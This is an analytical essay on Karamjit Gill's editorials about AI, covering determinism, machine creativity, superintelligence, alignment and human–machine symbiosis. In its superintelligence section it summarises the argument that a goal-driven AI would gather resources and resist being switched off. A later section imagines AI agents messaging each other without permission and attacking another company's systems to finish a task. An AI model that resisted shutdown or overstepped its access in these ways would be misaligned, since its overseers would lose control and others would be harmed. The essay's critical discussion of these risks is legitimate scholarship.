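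Ennals is concerned more with responsibility than with admiration. He cites banks that treated AI as "money machines", let technologies they didn't understand drive their decisions, and then pleaded ignorance when the system collapsed. The tribute also applies the Faust story to universities. Academics feel pressure to "sell our souls" by writing and thinking as the authorities prescribe, and the more they comply, the harder they are to tell from computers.

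### Do the images make AI look unstoppable?

Gill ends the 2020 editorial on prediction with Cooley's remark that people build the future rather than discover it. Four pages earlier, Gill says that the prediction paradigm spread from universities to the high-tech world "like a tsunami". That comparison fits poorly with Cooley's remark, because people don't build tsunamis and can only run from them.

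Tudge and Schmitt (2026) say in *Acting Upon Us* that scholars of science and technology have conclusively rejected technological determinism. Gill rejects it too. He also compares prediction to a tsunami and a virus, but says that human intervention can control both. Ennals likewise wanted people to "regain control of our technological destiny", although "destiny" usually means something people can't control.

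The images don't contradict the argument outright, but they make it less persuasive. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* describes the work of two researchers who argue that power over social choices shapes the future, and that the people who hold this power find it convenient if technology looks inevitable. A critic who calls AI a tsunami also makes it look inevitable, which is the sellers' best argument.

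Pygmalion, Narcissus and Faust don't have this fault, because each does something he could have left undone. The genie image is only partly accurate. It fits an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded, because nobody can recall it. But a company can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, and a legislature can forbid a use, as the European Union did with emotion recognition at work.

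The 2020 editorial also contains a more useful account of how people lose control, in Gill's summary of an article by Cristianini and Scantamburlo. They discuss platforms and scoring systems that people are free to join or leave. Staying out has few disadvantages at first, but these grow as more people join, until the system reaches a "Nash equilibrium", where nobody can do better by changing course alone. Cristianini and Scantamburlo ask whether a business today can realistically stay off the internet. Although every step was somebody's choice, no single person can easily leave by the end. This explains the feeling of helplessness that Gill describes without appealing to a force of nature. It also gives a reason for the legal and social limits he wants, since people who can't leave one by one may still be able to change the rules together.

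### Is AI only mimicking creativity?

In the May 2024 editorial, Gill adopts Nadin's view that computation "only mimics creative aspects without being creative", and mimics meanings without being meaningful. Nadin's example is a program that wins at chess but misses what matters most, that people created the game and in doing so expressed what they knew about learning, reward and beauty. Nadin describes deep learning as "extremely effective data processing" and holds that machines only react, while living things anticipate.

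A mathematical result from 2026 is a hard test for this view. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution that month to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. The article also describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, a defender of Nadin could argue that the result was borrowed.

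This is much harder to say about matrix multiplication, which means multiplying two square grids of numbers. With the school method, doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by 8. Decades of research had reduced that factor to about 5.2 for very large grids, and many researchers expected it to reach 4 eventually. Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an OpenAI system proved that the work grows as the width to the power 9/4, a factor of about 4.8, and that no method can do better. Hilton's chapter starts from the principle that a machine only imitates unless it is independent of its programmer. No programmer could have supplied this answer, because nobody knew it.

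These successes were not isolated. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Most of the AI results among the top 300 problems were not counterexamples, which can be a matter of patient searching. Counterexamples made up a fifth of those results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

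So if Nadin's claim is about what machines can produce, it is wrong. It could instead be about what happens inside them, but then no theorem could count against it, and Gill can't use it to predict what AI will fail to do. The chess argument is stronger, since people posed all these problems, but most human work doesn't meet its standard either. Grigori Perelman didn't pose the Poincaré conjecture, and nobody thinks his proof of it was mimicry.

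This evidence counts less against Cave's point about songs. A proof is valid whoever found it and whatever they went through, but a listener may value a song about grief partly because it came from someone who had grieved. An identical song by a machine would lack that part of the value.

Gill's concern with purposes has held up best. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object that companies use famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them was only ever a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Their objection closely resembles Weizenbaum's complaint about instrumental reason, because the companies pursue a measurable end efficiently without asking what it was for.

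The medallists' argument doesn't depend on Nadin's claim that computation is closed to meaning. Even if an AI system understood its own proof perfectly, mathematicians would still have to work through the proof to understand it themselves. The system might help by explaining the proof to them, and that use of AI ought to be welcome in Gill's tradition of machines that extend human skill.

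## What does Gill say about superintelligence and alignment, and what does Gill propose instead?

Gill's criticism of AI's purposes usually concerns what companies want from their machines. A superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, might also pursue goals nobody intended. Gill (2016) takes this possibility seriously in the February editorial *Artificial super intelligence*. Gill argues that AI and several other new technologies pose existential risks to human societies, and calls for policy measures and regulation even if no breakthrough seems imminent.

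### Existential risk in the 2016 editorial

The most alarming view Gill reports in the editorial is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, that self-improving AI could enslave or destroy humanity if it wished. In Gill's account, Bostrom doubts that people could control such machines, but thinks the machines would keep "human-friendly" values if their makers had programmed the right ones. Gill doesn't cite Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and leaves out its main argument, that a machine can be dangerous without wishing anyone harm. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach once someone has switched the machine off. So even a machine with a mundane goal would have reasons to gather resources and resist its owners.

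Such a machine would be a pure case of instrumental reason, because it would find efficient means to its end without evaluating whether that end was good. Gill doesn't make this connection, though it would link his oldest theme to the debate about superintelligence. Cheng-hung Tsai comes close to it in an article that Gill summarises in *Ethics of engagement* (2020). Tsai argues that intelligence is only reasoning about the means to a given goal, while a wise agent can also deliberate about final goals.

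Edward Geist, who replied to Bostrom in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is less worried about superintelligence but thinks AI might still be extremely dangerous, because it could amplify human stupidity. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. AI that made existing weapons faster, cheaper and deadlier could upset that balance even if it were not especially clever. Geist adds that a machine able to carry out elaborate plans but without self-awareness could be far more dangerous than a mechanical version of a human mind. If so, AI could be dangerous even if Nadin is right that computers only mimic understanding.

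Gill also reports a practical argument from Seth Baum and Bruce Tonn. The standard moral case for confronting catastrophic threats rests on benefits in the far future, which don't motivate everyone. Baum and Tonn reply that people can probably deal with most of the total threat through actions that serve what they already care about. One example in the editorial is encryption that quantum computers can't break, which would protect citizens and companies from spying and also make it harder to set up a totalitarian government. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can support this encryption for the protection from spying alone. The argument is weaker for dangers peculiar to very capable machines, since some precautions against those bring no benefit until the machines exist.

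Gill mocks only the researchers who call technology neutral. He imagines one saying "don't bother me with social responsibility sermons!" and insisting that researchers only build tools, which society can use for good or evil.

The same issue carried *Racing to the precipice*, in which Stuart Armstrong and colleagues model teams competing to build powerful AI first. A team can go faster by cutting precautions, and the danger is greatest when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a stronger reason to cut precautions. The article contrasts this with the nuclear arms race, because an AI could harm its own makers, whereas a country's own arsenal doesn't usually endanger it directly. Gill's journal published this explanation of why people who understand the danger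 of AI might still build it two years before the Pygmalion editorial.

### From runaway machines to company misuse

By August 2020 Gill's emphasis had moved to technology companies. Gill wrote that people should follow the debates about ethics and alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend or value) and also work out how these companies had misappropriated AI research for profit.

Articles in the journal continued to discuss existential risk, and Gill summarised both sides. He first covered Neri and Cozman, who argue that experts created the public's sense of existential risk from imagined scenarios instead of actual events, such as the crash of a self-driving car. Two months later he covered Roberto Musa Giuliano, who compares talk of superintelligence with religious language but insists that this doesn't invalidate the concerns about existential risk. The subject plays little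 part in Gill's own arguments after 2016, though, and when he returns to it in 2023, he presents it mainly as a strange belief of the technology industry.

Gill (2022), in *Machine learning*, passes on an argument from the philosopher Evan Selinger that connects the two concerns. Selinger compares a superintelligence whose goals always matched its owner's to Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised deportations to the death camps, because it would carry out its owner's aims with ruthless efficiency and no conscience. On this view, solving the technical problem of control would make misuse worse. This is a better reason for looking beyond alignment than any of Gill's own, at least where alignment means obedience.

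### The case against the ethical machine

Gill uses "ethical machine" for the idea that engineers can build ethics into a computer system, or that the system can learn it. *Actionable ethics* (Gill, 2022), the January editorial, lists four things that drive belief in this idea, and the October editorial repeats them almost word for word. A council that allocates social housing can illustrate them. The officials want decisions without prejudice, in the scientific tradition. They assume that calculating a score for each applicant makes the decision objective. They treat the records behind the score as plain facts, although someone had to decide what to count and how. Finally, they see the program as extending their own intelligence, as earlier machines extended the body, and conclude that it extends their ethics too.

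This list explains why people might believe in ethical machines, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Gill's argument against the idea is that human values are diverse, social, cultural and contextual, and so "do not fit into the logic of the AI machine". In 2020 Gill had similarly argued that morals evolved over centuries as learned behaviour, and that nobody can simply translate them into logical rules.

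The argument is hard to assess because Gill uses "alignment" in several senses. The term usually means that engineers adjust a machine to human values, but Gill also uses it for people adjusting their values to the machine. In 2016 Gill asked whether people should have to accommodate machines, for example by conforming to the path of Google's self-driving car. In the January 2022 issue, Lea Köstler and Ringo Ossewaarde found that the German government presented its AI future as an unquestioned reality to which citizens must adapt. In the June 2022 editorial, Gill extends the worry to governments that fit their decisions to predictions.

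These problems need different remedies. Getting a chatbot to respect its users' values doesn't stop a council from reorganising its housing office around a score. In January 2022 Gill said that how to align machines with human values was "not important". But in May 2024 Gill asked how to design AI tools that align with societal goals such as trust, so he doesn't seem to reject alignment in the usual sense altogether.

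### Can a machine learn values that nobody can write down?

Gill's argument is strong against hand-written moral rules. Suppose a programmer tells a care robot to respect patients' wishes, and a confused patient asks to go home to a wife who died years ago. The programmer adds an exception for confusion. The robot then needs a rule for recognising confusion, and another for confused patients who correctly report pain. The list of rules has no obvious end, and a good nurse handles such cases without one.

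Developers of current systems mostly train them without turning morality into logic. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the model to give answers that score well on those predictions. They may also write principles in ordinary language and have a model use them to criticise and revise its answers.

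In 2020 Gill relayed Pereira's suggestion that machines may one day learn norms similar to ours by living alongside people. The January 2022 issue also includes Ahmed Izzidien's proposal to assess fairness with word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words that a program learns from how people use them. If morals are learned behaviour, as Gill says, a machine might learn some of them too.

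Alignment researchers can also reply that they don't need one true morality. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes a minimalist aim from a maximalist one. The minimalist aim is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist aim is to find the best scheme for a whole society or the world. Gill criticizes "a single universal logic of ethics", which is a maximalist aim. Gabriel looks for fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements. *New Perspectives on AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a constitution for AI that contains only norms about process and is continuously revised as technology and society change.

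Researchers working on "pluralistic alignment" try to represent the disagreement itself. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) describe systems that present a range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular group's values on request, or match the spread of opinion in a population.

A good reply in Gill's defence is that learned values can still flatten context. Suppose 60% of people want a medical chatbot to state a grave prognosis plainly, and 40% want it to ask first who should hear the news. A scoring program given only the question and the two answers will learn that the plain answer wins more often. If the developers train the chatbot purely to maximise that score, it will give the plain answer every time, despite the 60:40 split. They could give the scoring program facts about each user's background, but it would then be using people's group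 membership to predict what they want as individuals, which is close to what Gill objects to. It would be better for the chatbot to ask the user. But some decisions allow only one outcome. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, accurately representing the public's disagreement doesn't settle who gets it.

Gill's journal has since published a related criticism. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, describe alignment as a bridge between the statistical patterns a model has learned and the values engineers add to steer it away from unwanted behaviour. They argue that this focus on control weakens people's capacity to make more substantive ethical judgements and political decisions about how to live with AI.

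But differences in values don't rule out every general standard. Laws and medical codes also apply to people who disagree about ethics, and they are tolerable partly because people can contest and change them. So Gill's argument is more convincing as a point about who chooses a system's principles, and who can overrule it, than as a claim about what computers can learn. In an article that Gill summarised in October 2020, Giuseppe D'Acquisto suggests that designers disclose the criteria for settling conflicts between values, and that a trusted central body collect reports of harmful outcomes. D'Acquisto also wants people to resist the temptation to hold machines responsible for their decisions.

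### Failures that no company wanted

AI can go wrong in ways other than corporate misuse. For example, a company might test a group of AI agents on a hard task, and the agents might message each other without permission and attack another company's systems to complete it.

"Misappropriation for profit" would poorly describe conduct that nobody at the company wanted. Gill could fairly answer that the company chose to run the test and was responsible for the safeguards. But even a company that accepts full responsibility needs to know how to keep its agents within limits, which is what alignment usually means. Diverse human values are hardly an obstacle here, because people with very different values can agree that an agent shouldn't break into someone else's computers.

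### The pilot and the automated aircraft

Gill instead proposes human–machine symbiosis, in which machines extend human skill. In another editorial, Gill (2016) says that such symbiosis makes work more productive and people more expert. Gill also reports Cooley's warning that turning experience into data can make a person "an appendage of the machine".

The February editorial illustrates symbiosis with an example from a writer named Boyd. When jets replaced propeller aircraft, pilots had to learn which tasks to hand over to the automated systems and which to keep. In the F-35 fighter, a helmet connected to sensors around the aircraft lets the pilot "see through" the plane, which comes to feel like an extension of the pilot's body.

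*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) quotes a passage about cosmonauts that shows the problem with giving each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. No automatic system is perfectly reliable, so sooner or later a person has to take over, and someone who has only been watching may have lost the skill.

Some invented figures show how this affects the division of work. Suppose the autopilot botches one landing in 10 million. A pilot who regularly lands by hand botches one normal landing in 100,000, and one in 100 when the automation suddenly fails. A pilot who never lands by hand botches one in 10 of those emergency landings. The table gives the number of botched landings in 10 million flights.

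| Pilot's routine | Automation fails once in 10,000 flights | Automation fails once in 10 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Never lands by hand | 101 | 1.1 |
| Lands by hand on 1 flight in 20 | 16 | 6 |

With the less reliable automation, the practice causes about 5 botched landings and prevents 90. With the more reliable automation, it does more harm than good, unless pilots can practise in a simulator instead. So the safety case for preserving human skill depends on how often the automation fails and how badly people cope when it does. Gill argues for symbiosis without discussing either.

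The pilot is also an unusually favourable example, because pilots and passengers both want to land safely. Symbiosis is a relationship between a machine and its operator, but most of the people harmed in Gill's account of prediction aren't operators. A lender's employee, for example, could work in perfect symbiosis with software that exploits customers. Similarly, an F-35 pilot who feels at one with the aircraft can still bomb the wrong target. Gill presents the F-35 helmet as a model without asking Weizenbaum's question about ends. Stockman is warier in *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis*, and questions enthusiasm for closer interaction with these systems.

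Companies can easily adopt the language of symbiosis too. Guest quotes IBM's description of human-centred AI as systems that "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities". Guest proposes a more demanding test of whether a particular use of a machine enhances a person's abilities, harmlessly replaces some of their mental work, or displaces the ability itself. A calculator saves time for an adult who can already add, but it may stop a child from learning how. The test therefore applies to the relationship between person and machine rather than to the device, as Gill's idea of symbiosis requires.

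### Buber, Shiva and the question of power

In May 2024 Gill asked whether a symbiosis drawing on Martin Buber and on Shiva's dance could be an alternative to the Faustian bargain. In *I and Thou* (1923), the Jewish philosopher Buber distinguished two ways of relating to the world. In an I–It relation a person treats something as an object to use or study, and in an I–Thou relation a person meets another as a whole being. The cosmic dance of the Hindu god Shiva traditionally represents creation and destruction. Gill calls it a dance of "harmony", perhaps thinking of partners who move together without either controlling the other.

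Gill raises the idea in a single sentence and doesn't develop it. It is hard to read him as saying that a computer could be a Thou, because his next sentence recalls Weizenbaum's warning that humans and computers belong to "separate and incommensurable realms". A more plausible reading is that machines should leave people more time for each other. Nadin, for instance, accepts that AI could free doctors from typing up records. A doctor could spend the time saved talking to patients, but a manager could also use it to book more appointments.

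Gill wants the public to take part in decisions about AI. In January 2022, Gill agreed with Cooley that soul-searching among scientists isn't enough and that the wider public must be involved. Gill had already wondered in 2016 whether "digital collectives", such as groups of consumers, might become more powerful than corporations. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes a similar ideal, in which AI is a shared good that communities create for themselves and "enoughness" limits extraction.

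Gill doesn't say who would take part, how they would settle disagreements, or how anyone would test whether a system had become symbiotic. He also doesn't say what power the public would have over a company that refused to cooperate. The Lucas Aerospace workers faced this problem in the 1970s. They had expertise and a detailed plan, but management rejected the plan, and the workers had no power to make the company carry it out.
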